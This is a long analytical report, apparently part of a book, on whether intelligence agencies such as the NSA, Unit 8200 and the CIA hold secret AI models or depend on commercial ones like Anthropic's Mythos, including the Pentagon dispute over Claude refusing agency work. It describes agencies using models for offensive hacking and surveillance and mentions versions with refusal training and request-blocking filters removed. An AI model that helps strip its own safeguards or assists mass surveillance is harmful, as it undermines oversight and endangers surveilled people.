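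Other documents show the NSA getting around encryption without breaking the mathematics behind it. Penetrating Hard Targets was also meant to help "steer IT products and standards in a SIGINT-friendly [signals intelligence] direction". Another project, Owning the Net, altered hardware and software to take control of an adversary's network. The suspected hidden key in Dual_EC_DRBG would fit the same policy. In September 2013 the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica reported that the NSA also worked to influence the design of commercial products, sometimes with the makers' cooperation. According to Dawn, *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had back doors into exported American equipment and access to security products from companies such as Juniper Networks.

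The agency's work on virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between a user and a distant network, is harder to interpret. The Intercept's *Sloppy U.S. Spies Misused Covert Network for Personal Shopping* (2017) reported that internal newsletters show the NSA had begun systematically trying to break into VPNs by the first half of 2005. Stolen keys and badly configured equipment could explain much of its later success. In 2015 academic cryptographers suggested another explanation, which relies on many VPNs using the same public numbers in the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

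The earlier example of that exchange used powers of 2 and the remainders after dividing by 11. An eavesdropper could list all ten powers and their remainders once, then look up the secret number behind anything that anyone sent. An 8 would come from 2³, and a 5 from 2⁴. Real systems use numbers far too large for a table, but most of the work in one published attack also depends only on the shared public numbers. An agency could do that work once and then read many people's traffic with relatively little extra computation. It would need an enormous computer but no secret mathematics. Nobody outside the NSA has confirmed that the agency did this.

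Snowden told Guardian readers in June 2013 that strong encryption was reliable if properly implemented, and that the NSA often got around it through weak security on the devices at either end. His opinion has some value as evidence because he had seen many of the documents, but he was not a cryptanalyst and may not have had access to the agency's best code-breaking results.

### What the leak could have missed

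In these documents, the NSA's clearest advantages are its data and its access to other people's systems, while its methods were often borrowed. SKYNET ran a random forest, a published classifier, using MapReduce, a method Google had described in 2004 for dividing work among many machines. It also had partners at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. This is only moderate evidence against a large secret lead in machine learning, because random forests suit tables of features well, and with seven known couriers to learn from, even a much more advanced method might not have done better.

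The collection is also incomplete. Snowden could take only documents he could access, and the newspapers published only some of those. The Post's budget excerpts have cuts in almost every list, and Parsons's *NSA Summaries* indexes the rest from documents released piecemeal over several years. A new attack on a cipher would probably be in one of the most restricted compartments, so its absence from the published documents is only weak evidence that no such attack exists.

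The documents' age is a bigger limitation on what they can show about AI. The SKYNET slides date from a few months before a neural network won an image-recognition contest, which led much of the field to adopt deep learning. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, four years after Snowden left. His documents therefore cannot show whether the NSA has since trained such a model. They show that in 2012 its analysts were still using published methods to find couriers, so if the agency now has a large lead in general-purpose AI, it probably built most of that lead after the leak.

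## What agencies say about AI, and the systems they have built

Snowden's documents stop in 2013. For later years, outsiders depend mostly on officials' statements and on a few systems that journalists and researchers have described. The most direct statement came in 2024, when WIRED asked Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's research director, whether the agency had secretly built large language models before companies did, much as GCHQ had discovered public-key encryption before universities did. Herrera said that it could not have, because of the law on Americans' data and the cost of building such models.

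Herrera's denial is weak evidence by itself, since he would have had to say the same thing if a secret model existed. He also had motives for giving this answer. It reassured Americans that the NSA had not fed their emails into a machine, and an official who wants looser rules or more money benefits from explaining how much he cannot do. But he gave reasons that outsiders can check without trusting him.

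### The law on Americans' data

Companies copy a large part of the public web to train language models, including much text by or about identifiable people. American intelligence agencies are less free to do this because Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets them collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. In *The Collection Fallacy*, a law-journal comment that criticises how these rules apply to AI, Feldman (2026) writes that agencies generally count information as collected once one of their components receives it.

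The rules assume that information sits in separate records, as in a database. The Defense Department's version lets agencies keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. A trained model has no separate record to delete, so Feldman argued that an agency obliged to remove one document might have to discard the whole model. John Beieler, who led AI work for the Director of National Intelligence, said in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) that nobody could guarantee that a model had forgotten one item. The sharing rules also cause problems, because everyone who used the model might need permission to see everything in its training data.

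Government lawyers addressed the problem in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). Under the guidance, an agency that acquires a finished model does not generally "collect" the data used to train it. If the agency then trains the model further on its own intercepts, the privacy rules for those intercepts apply, and the rules on searching a database may apply to every question an analyst types into it. The NSA can therefore buy a model trained on Americans' web pages with much less legal trouble than it would have training one itself. Feldman concluded that cautious agency lawyers will treat the guidance as ruling out in-house models, which fits Herrera's answer.

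The obstacle is real, but "could not" is too strong. The 1981 order expressly allows agencies to collect publicly available information about Americans under their approved procedures, so it restricts what they do with web pages but doesn't ban them from having any. Just Security pointed out that the government buys detailed records of Americans' movements and communications from data brokers, and that its foreign intelligence programmes collect more without a warrant. Feldman, who wants the rules changed, names no agency that gave up a model because of them. One of his examples suggests that some fine-tuning is legally easy. Scale AI trained Meta's Llama model further on military doctrine, the law of war and intelligence guides, which presumably contain little private information about Americans, and the result is in use on classified networks.

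The government does not always interpret the law as the public does. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk under secret court orders. Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. A secret language model could also have had a secret legal justification, but then more lawyers and overseers would have known about the model.

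### The cost of being first

Herrera made a similar point to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, saying that large language models are expensive to make and cheap to use. Whether this supports his denial depends on which models he meant.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was among the first language models that could attempt a wide range of tasks from a few written examples. It has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

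6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

If a chip of that time sustained 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, about 1,200 of them would have finished the training run in a hundred days. Renting them would have cost several million dollars, which the NSA could easily have paid. Training the hypothetical trillion-weight model in the opening section would take almost 400 times as many operations. Cost was therefore a good reason for an agency not to compete with the companies in 2024, but it is unlikely to have stopped one from training the earlier model before they did.

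A more likely explanation is that the NSA did not foresee how well large models would work. In May 2023 Herrera, the agency's head of research, told The Record that AI was developing "at a level much faster than I ever expected". He had never thought it could help with research itself, and was beginning to change his mind. He told MeriTalk that ChatGPT was "a fundamental change in AI". These remarks are better evidence than the denial, because nobody had accused him of hiding anything. He would have had less reason to be surprised if his own staff had already built such a model. He may have been pretending, or he may have been kept out of a secret AI programme, though it would be odd to run a large one without him.

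The NSA also appeared to be catching up. The Record reported that in 2023 its director, General Paul Nakasone, said the agency had just finished a 60-day study of how generative AI could affect it. By July 2024 more than 7,000 analysts had begun using generative AI in pilot projects, according to Defense One (2024). GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* reported that Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said there were more than 170 such projects, many of which served as learning opportunities for staff.

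Two years later, David Imbordino, who heads the cybersecurity directorate, still spoke mostly about future uses of AI. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), he said the agency was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". If the agency had a long private lead in language models, it would probably have started using them on its intercepts years earlier, because it has always had more material than its staff can read.

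These officials all work for the same agency and were speaking in public, so their statements are not independent. The pilots are better evidence, because it would be expensive to train 7,000 people just to maintain a pretence.

Officials also often say that the NSA has used AI for a long time. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "decades", DiMolfetta reported. This is true, but it is little evidence about language models, since speech recognisers and SKYNET's random forest are AI too. Kosiba also said the transformative change was in what the new models could do.

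Herrera's answer fits this evidence fairly well for the NSA up to 2024. It cannot show what the agency has done since, and American privacy law does not bind other governments.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

An agency can make its own AI system in three ways. It can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights, which is the most expensive option. It can fine-tune somebody else's finished model by training it further on new material, which changes the weights. Or it can configure a model without changing the weights, by writing instructions and connecting the model to the agency's own documents, from which software fetches relevant passages whenever a user asks a question. News reports may describe all three as "developing an AI".

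In March 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, was training a large language model, not just configuring one, on intercepted Palestinian conversations. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The Guardian's article, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, reported that the material included text messages as well as telephone calls.

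Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a public lecture that the army set up a team after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The unit first tried to use OpenAI's model, but the company refused to give it direct access or let it install the model on an internal, offline system. Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents, and the unit wanted one that understood spoken dialects. These dialects hardly appear in writing on the internet, but the unit had been recording them for years.

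It therefore gathered what Sayedoff described as all the Arabic data that the State of Israel had ever had. A call in which someone says he is waiting outside the school is worthless to an analyst, but one security source told +972 Magazine that it was "gold" for training a model in the dialect, because it was another example of how people speak.

The unit had data but lacked expertise, and the project made little progress until October 2023, when Israel called up reservists for the war in Gaza. Some of them worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, and one source said they brought knowledge previously limited to "a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Ori Goshen, a founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees took part in the project during their reserve duty. Google said such service had nothing to do with the company.

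One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. That might be 200 billion tokens, or one-hundredth of the 20 trillion in the invented frontier run. Suppose the model had ten billion weights, a figure chosen only for illustration. Training it from scratch would take

6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

or a ten-thousandth of the frontier run. Thirty-five modern chips could finish in about ten days. A state can therefore afford to train a language model of its own without coming anywhere near the companies' largest ones. It is also possible that the unit did not start from scratch. It could have taken an open model with some knowledge of Arabic and fine-tuned it on the conversations, and none of the public accounts settles which it did.

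The model was supposed to answer questions about individuals. Goshen said, for example, that an officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met instead of searching several databases. Unit 8200 was already using smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls and to find people whose words suggested anger or "troublemaking". Sources said the smaller models had increased arrests in the West Bank, partly because commanders who knew no Arabic could now pick suspects from translated intercepts. One source told +972 Magazine that "sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

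Goshen conceded that such models often give answers that make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch worried that officers would treat a model's guesses as grounds for suspicion. Nobody has published an error rate for this model. The report mentions a rate of 10% for Lavender, a program the army used to choose people to bomb in Gaza. But Lavender scored people for signs of membership in a militant group, so that rate cannot be applied to a chatbot. Intelligence sources thought accuracy was not the most pressing problem in the West Bank, because a vague suspicion can be enough to hold someone without trial.

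There is strong evidence that the model existed, since three security sources confirmed it, Sayedoff described it in public, and Goshen spoke under his own name. Evidence about its quality is poor because the figure of 100 billion words comes from one anonymous source, the army would not answer specific questions, and it was unclear whether anyone had used the model. The sources would know what the unit built but had no obvious way to compare it with the companies' unreleased models, and none claimed that it was better in general.

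Unit 8200 also kept its intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that in September 2025 Microsoft cut off the Israeli military's access to the technology behind that archive. Microsoft said that storing the surveillance data there had broken its terms.

### The CIA's Osiris and an early contractor

The CIA's best-known system, Osiris, is technically much less ambitious. It summarises public and commercially available information, citing the source of each point, and analysts can ask it follow-up questions. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024, according to Bajak. The CIA developed Osiris, but the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said it ran on several companies' models. Osiris is therefore at least mainly a configured system, though the CIA may have done some fine-tuning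 that he did not mention.

Mulchandani is a good source on Osiris because he was speaking on the record about his own agency's product. He would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. He said the CIA was trying all the major models and committing to none, partly because the best model kept changing. If the CIA had a better model of its own, it might have kept it out of Osiris, because the quality of the answers could have revealed that the model existed.

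The Defense Intelligence Agency was an early customer for generative AI. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, the contractor Rhombus Power used it in Sable Spear, the agency's operation against Chinese fentanyl traffickers. The software summarized evidence for possible criminal cases. The operation found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had found alone, and 400% more people. This does not show that the agency was ahead of public research, because a company that followed published research could have built such a tool. Researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had described its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019.

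In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures and maps, asked companies to propose a new kind of generative model for its images. Its director of innovation, Mark Munsell, told Bajak that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography". The agency presumably asked because it did not already have such a model.

British agencies are also developing their own language models, according to +972 Magazine, which gave no details. Outsiders can conclude very little from this without knowing how large the models are or whether they began as company models.

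### Sentient and the satellites

The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, has a secret system called Sentient. Work on it began in about 2010. The office later released heavily censored documents in response to Freedom of Information Act requests, and The Verge described the programme in 2019.

Sentient's task is to determine where satellites should look next. Suppose one satellite picks up an unfamiliar radar signal from a ship in port. A person might take hours to notice it and request a photograph, and the ship might be gone by then. Sentient is meant to learn what normal activity looks like, detect that the signal is unusual, and automatically direct another satellite to the port.

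The agency could be ahead in coordinating different kinds of sensor, because few companies have had so many to coordinate or so much reason to do it. That lead would be limited to one application and would not require a general model. The agency built the system for its own use, but the public documents do not explain how it trained the parts that learn, or whether it fine-tuned existing models for some of them. The documents are authentic, so they are good evidence that the programme exists and of what it is for. They are much weaker evidence that the system works well, because the agency chose what to release and outsiders cannot test the system.

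### IARPA's published programmes

IARPA's language programmes are far easier to judge because the outside researchers it pays publish their results. Babel, which began in 2012, paid teams to build speech recognisers for languages with few transcribed recordings. A company building an English recogniser could train it on thousands of hours of transcribed speech, but an agency that suddenly needed to search calls in another language might have only a few dozen. The teams trained their recognisers on this small amount, increasingly adding recordings in other languages.

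A later programme, MATERIAL, worked on systems that take an analyst's question in English, search documents and recordings in a language such as Somali, and summarise in English why each result might be relevant. HIATUS looks for features of writing style that identify an author, and for ways to disguise them. BENGAL studies how large language models fail, for example by giving biased answers or revealing sensitive information.

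The early recognisers in these programmes were often small models trained from scratch, while later teams commonly fine-tuned models that universities or companies had already published. Outsiders can read the papers and in many cases repeat the experiments, so the evidence is much better than for Sentient. The programmes' research topics also show what the agencies could not readily buy, such as speech recognition for languages with few paying customers.

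In its own technology journal, the NSA (2025) described a project with the Georgia Tech Research Institute that uses large language models to forecast cyber threats.

### Chinese military and security systems

China's military discloses some of its AI work through its researchers' papers and its units' advertisements for suppliers. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers had described that June. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

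The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. The claim deserves little weight. Fine-tuning on so few records can teach a model military vocabulary and the style of answer that officers want, but is unlikely to add much general ability. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the ban was hard to enforce once anyone could download the weights.

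Chinese units have since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen of that year's military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Most of this work appears to be fine-tuning or configuration. Open weights suit military buyers because they can run the models on an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the public internet), and the developer can't withdraw the models later.

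Less is known about the civilian security services. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned users working on code for a tool to monitor protests in Western countries. The tool apparently ran on Llama. Its promoters claimed to send reports to the Chinese authorities, including intelligence officers. OpenAI could not confirm that, and contractors have an obvious reason to exaggerate who their customers are.

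A procurement notice is good evidence of what a unit wanted, but not of what it received. The notices and papers suggest that ordinary Chinese military units had no access to a better secret model, since one would have reduced their need for Llama and DeepSeek. A small, highly secret programme at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, would probably not advertise for suppliers or let its staff publish, so these records are unlikely to reveal one.

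## Commercial models inside the agencies

Chinese military units advertised for DeepSeek's models, apparently because they had nothing better of their own. American intelligence agencies have also worked hard to get commercial models. One of these efforts became unusually public in 2026 because the Pentagon was trying to exclude the supplier. Such deals are the best available evidence that an agency has better access than other customers. They are also some evidence that agencies don't have better models of their own, since an agency that did would have less need to buy one.

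### Four forms of access

DiMolfetta pointed out that when an official says an agency has "access" to a model, this may mean that the agency uses a service the company runs, has a copy inside government systems, or is allowed to test the model. Company engineers working at the agency are another form of access, usually combined with one of the others.

| Form of access | Where the model runs | What the agency gains | What the company can still do |
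|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hosted service | the company's or a cloud provider's computers | the newest version, with no chips to run | refuse requests, change the model or cut off access |
| Copy on an air-gapped network | computers cut off from the public internet | a model that can work on secret documents | very little, until the agency wants a newer version |
| Early access for testing | either | use of the model before other customers | limit how long and for what purpose |
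| Company engineers on site | either | a model adapted to the agency's work | withdraw the engineers |

An agency's most secret work usually requires the air-gapped copy, because analysts' questions can reveal as much as documents. An analyst who asks about a weakness in one type of foreign router, for example, reveals that the agency is interested in that router. The drawback is that the copy stays as it was when it was installed, while the company keeps improving the version it sells to everyone else.

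### Deployments up to 2025

In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies. The model could read files that users gave it but did not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not turn up in its answers to another. Analysts got GPT-4 there about fourteen months after its public release in March 2023, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-4o, within a week of Microsoft's announcement.

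In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its newer models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos isn't an intelligence agency, but the agreement showed that a leading company would install its model weights outside its own data centres for a government customer. Intelligence agencies had earlier used an old version of a public product, but in June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security agencies and not sold to the public. Some agencies were already using them. According to Anthropic, these models refused less often to work with classified material and were better at languages important to intelligence work.

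### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and he issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation lets the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, stop its contractors from using the company's products.

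Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a court in California found the first designation invalid and ruled that it unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges in Washington did not think the second law required hostile intent, only that the Pentagon's fears be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To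 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim in the lawsuit that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court still thought Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory supply updates. An agency with a copy is therefore safe from a sudden shutdown but depends on the company for the next version.

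The Pentagon's main worry was that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. Having its own secret model would have reduced this danger, but the Pentagon's lawyers probably could not have said so in open court.

### What anonymous officials said about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company considered it too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing and named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. Three days earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had described talks between the White House and the company about using the model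 across the government. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security.

Two later accounts differ about what the NSA did with the model. The Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive hacking and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there to adapt it. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, added that the NSA was exempt from the Pentagon's ban. In August the New York Times described a more modest use. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and was evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and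 Iran.

The NSA very probably used Mythos, since several news organisations reported that it did and their accounts agree on that point. It is much less certain whether the agency used the model to break into anything. Finding a weakness in a Chinese network is a step towards an attack, but an agency may find many such weaknesses without attacking.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, is the only named source and the least reliable on detail. He said in June that General Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him that Mythos needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The remark spread widely after The Economist quoted it. The magazine's defence editor then wrote that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. DiMolfetta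 reported both versions. Such testers often start with some access or knowledge that an outsider would lack, so the result is weak evidence of how Mythos would do against the same systems from outside. The correction does support the claim that the NSA was using the model.

Other parts of the government had less access. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had none in April, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

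### Losing Mythos 5

On 12 June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security, and the company had to pull back the release of Mythos 5 and its general-purpose version, Fable 5. Some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5. One of DiMolfetta's two anonymous sources thought the agency might keep earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who corrected Warner said the red teams no longer had Mythos at all, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

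The NSA thus lost a hacking tool because of a US government decision that was apparently aimed at someone else. This suggests that at least part of the agency's access ran through the company's service or depended on the company's permission. A copy of Mythos 5 on the agency's own computers would have been physically harder to take away, though lawyers could still have told staff to stop using it.

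Two weeks after the restrictions began, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His department did not say who they were or how it had chosen them, according to GovConWire. By late August the administration had lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA, but nobody has published the date its analysts got the model back.

Shared computing power is another weak point, because an agency that uses a company's chips has to share them with the other customers. Earlier in the year, the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to some 70 more companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

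### The June order and the memorandum

Two official documents from June 2026 are stronger evidence than any of these reports because anyone can read them. The first is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It requires several departments to create a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

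A developer may volunteer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under the order, this access comes with rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, so a model offered for testing would not automatically become available for spying. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

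The order also gives the NSA an advantage unrelated to running models. Together with the Treasury and CISA, the agency helps set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The NSA could then learn about flaws found by a company's model before the public does. Its tasks of spying and protecting systems conflict here, as they do over ciphers.

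Critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". Events in June lend this some support. After the restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration, and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. If companies cannot easily refuse, the NSA can rely on its early access more than the wording of the order implies.

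Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in early August and did not plan to release it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models it covered. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) had already objected that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress on the tests. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because an opponent could learn from them which attacks the government can detect. The secrecy also means that a company could give the NSA a model weeks before anyone else gets it, without outsiders ever finding out.

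The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), was signed on 5 June and covers AI in national security. It tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models, but lets them develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also tells them to buy faster, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use.

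That phrase is the clearest official statement that agency staff had worse models than the public. The memorandum addresses it to the people who run the agencies, who would know if it were false. But it describes the workforce in general, and a few hundred people in a compartment could have had better models. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

Other clauses are evidently a response to the quarrel with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or alter a model they depend on. They must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people read the rule on contracts as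 a reaction to the lawsuit. A government with its own equivalent of these models would have had much less reason to worry about being cut off.

### "All the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He said there were many conversations with the companies that make frontier models, but he did not name them, say which models the NSA was using, or say whether anyone had given it an unreleased one. His remarks also did not establish that the early-access programme was working yet. The programme was narrower than "all the models", since the White House had told developers that it would not cover those with open weights, which the NSA can simply download.

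The AI mission centre that Rudd announced the following month may help the agency make better use of what it buys, but it is not evidence of a new model. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the administration's AI task force met Anthropic and five other companies in December to discuss a voluntary safety accord. The Pentagon's designation had evidently not ended the government's dealings with Anthropic. The NSA also urged agencies that month to strengthen their encryption, partly because of discoveries by AI companies, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

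### Whether an agency with a better model would buy one

Kosiba's statement is weak evidence about what the NSA has, because the June order made testing models part of the agency's job. An official in his position would want all the commercial models whether or not the agency secretly had a better one of its own.

The reported use of Mythos is stronger evidence. Finding weaknesses in networks is central to the NSA's work, so the agency would be especially likely to have built its own model for it. Instead, it apparently used a company's model, let outside engineers in to adapt it, and got an exemption from a ban imposed by its parent department. The simplest explanation is that the NSA had no model of its own that was as good.

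The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how an agency with a better model would behave. Suppose, as a guess, that an agency without one would have a 90% chance of going to this much trouble, and an agency with one would have a 30% chance. The evidence then cuts the odds of a secret model to a third of what they were. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would end at about 4%, or 1 to 27. But if an agency with a better model would still have an 80% chance of doing all this, the odds would fall only to about 1 to 10, or 9%. That chance might be high for three main reasons.

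The purchases could be a cover, since an agency that stopped buying commercial models would attract attention. But a cover works only if outsiders know about the purchases, and the NSA did not announce that it was using Mythos. Anthropic did not list the agency among Glasswing's members, and the story came out through anonymous sources. This isn't conclusive, because foreign intelligence services might trust a leak more than a press release. The stronger evidence against a cover is that the agency let in Anthropic's engineers. They would be among the people quickest to notice signs of a better model, so an agency hiding one would be unlikely to invite them in for show.

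A smaller deception would be much easier. The NSA could find a software flaw with a secret tool and report that Mythos had found it. This would require only ordinary access to Mythos, so the NSA's having that access is not evidence against such a deception.

The NSA quite likely has a lead in something narrow while buying general models. An agency with the world's best transcriber of one Arabic dialect, or an unpublished attack on one cipher, would still want Mythos for finding flaws in software, so the purchases are not evidence against such a lead. But a narrow lead would not support the claim that the NSA has a better general model, because a better general model would be good at many things, including the ones the NSA was using Mythos for.

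The most serious objection is that agencies compartment secret work, so the red teams that used Mythos may not have known about a better model elsewhere in the agency. If a hacking model's attacks had a recognisable style, the agency might reserve it for a few targets and have other teams use a weaker commercial product.

Some senior people also wanted commercial models. Rudd discussed Mythos with a senator, Kosiba asked for more models in public, and the president ordered the agencies to close the gap. If a secret model existed, either the NSA's two most senior officials did not know about it, which seems unlikely for a project that would need a great many chips, or they knew and sought commercial models anyway. Avril Haines, who oversaw all the American intelligence agencies until January 2025, was among 17 former officials who asked the D.C. Circuit in October to reconsider its ruling,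 warning that it could limit the government's access to advanced AI. She was taking a side in a lawsuit and could not have disclosed a secret model, but she did not have to sign the brief.

The purchases are therefore substantial evidence that the NSA had no better general model in the middle of 2026, but hardly any evidence that it lacked a narrow system or an unpublished idea. They are weaker evidence about other countries' agencies. They also don't establish what the NSA might do next, since the memorandum lets agencies build models and calls for high-security computing centres to run advanced AI.

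### Ahead of the public, behind the laboratory

An agency with early access gets a model before the public but after the company that built it. In a hypothetical timetable, a laboratory finishes training a model on 1 January and tests it for two months. It gives the model to the NSA on 1 March, to trusted partners such as banks and software companies on 31 March, and to the public on 1 June. The NSA therefore has the model three months before the public and two months after the laboratory. By March the laboratory may also have begun training its next model, which the NSA has not seen.

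An agency can do more than an ordinary customer with the same model if its version has fewer restrictions. Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with hacking, and many run a separate program that blocks such requests. Removing these limits does not give the model new abilities, and the laboratory's own staff can also use unrestricted versions, usually before an agency does.

An agency can achieve more with a model than the laboratory that built it, even though the laboratory understands the model better. The engineers at the NSA were reportedly there to adapt Mythos, and the agency knows foreign networks in more detail than Anthropic does. It can also give a model secret documents, subject to the privacy rules, and may legally break into systems that a company may not. With these advantages, the agency could run the most effective hacking operation in the world.

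Most government staff may get new models later than the public does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, after a limited release to vetted organisations. Federal customers could not use it through OpenAI's approved government service until August.

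## AI laboratories' own code-breaking results

The NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in software and networks. By July 2026 Anthropic's researchers had used the same model to find flaws in the mathematics of ciphers, work that NSA mathematicians also do. By December Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. The NSA was by then telling the operators of secret government systems to replace their encryption faster.

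### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme. Its designers entered it in a competition NIST opened in 2022 for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at the company's customer prices.

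A HAWK public key is a disguised description of a very regular lattice (a grid of points in many dimensions), and the secret key removes the disguise. Researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of extra symmetry would help an attacker, but they did not know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Mythos read the published papers, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy abandoned the crucial idea as unworkable, but another made it work. Their human supervisor was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

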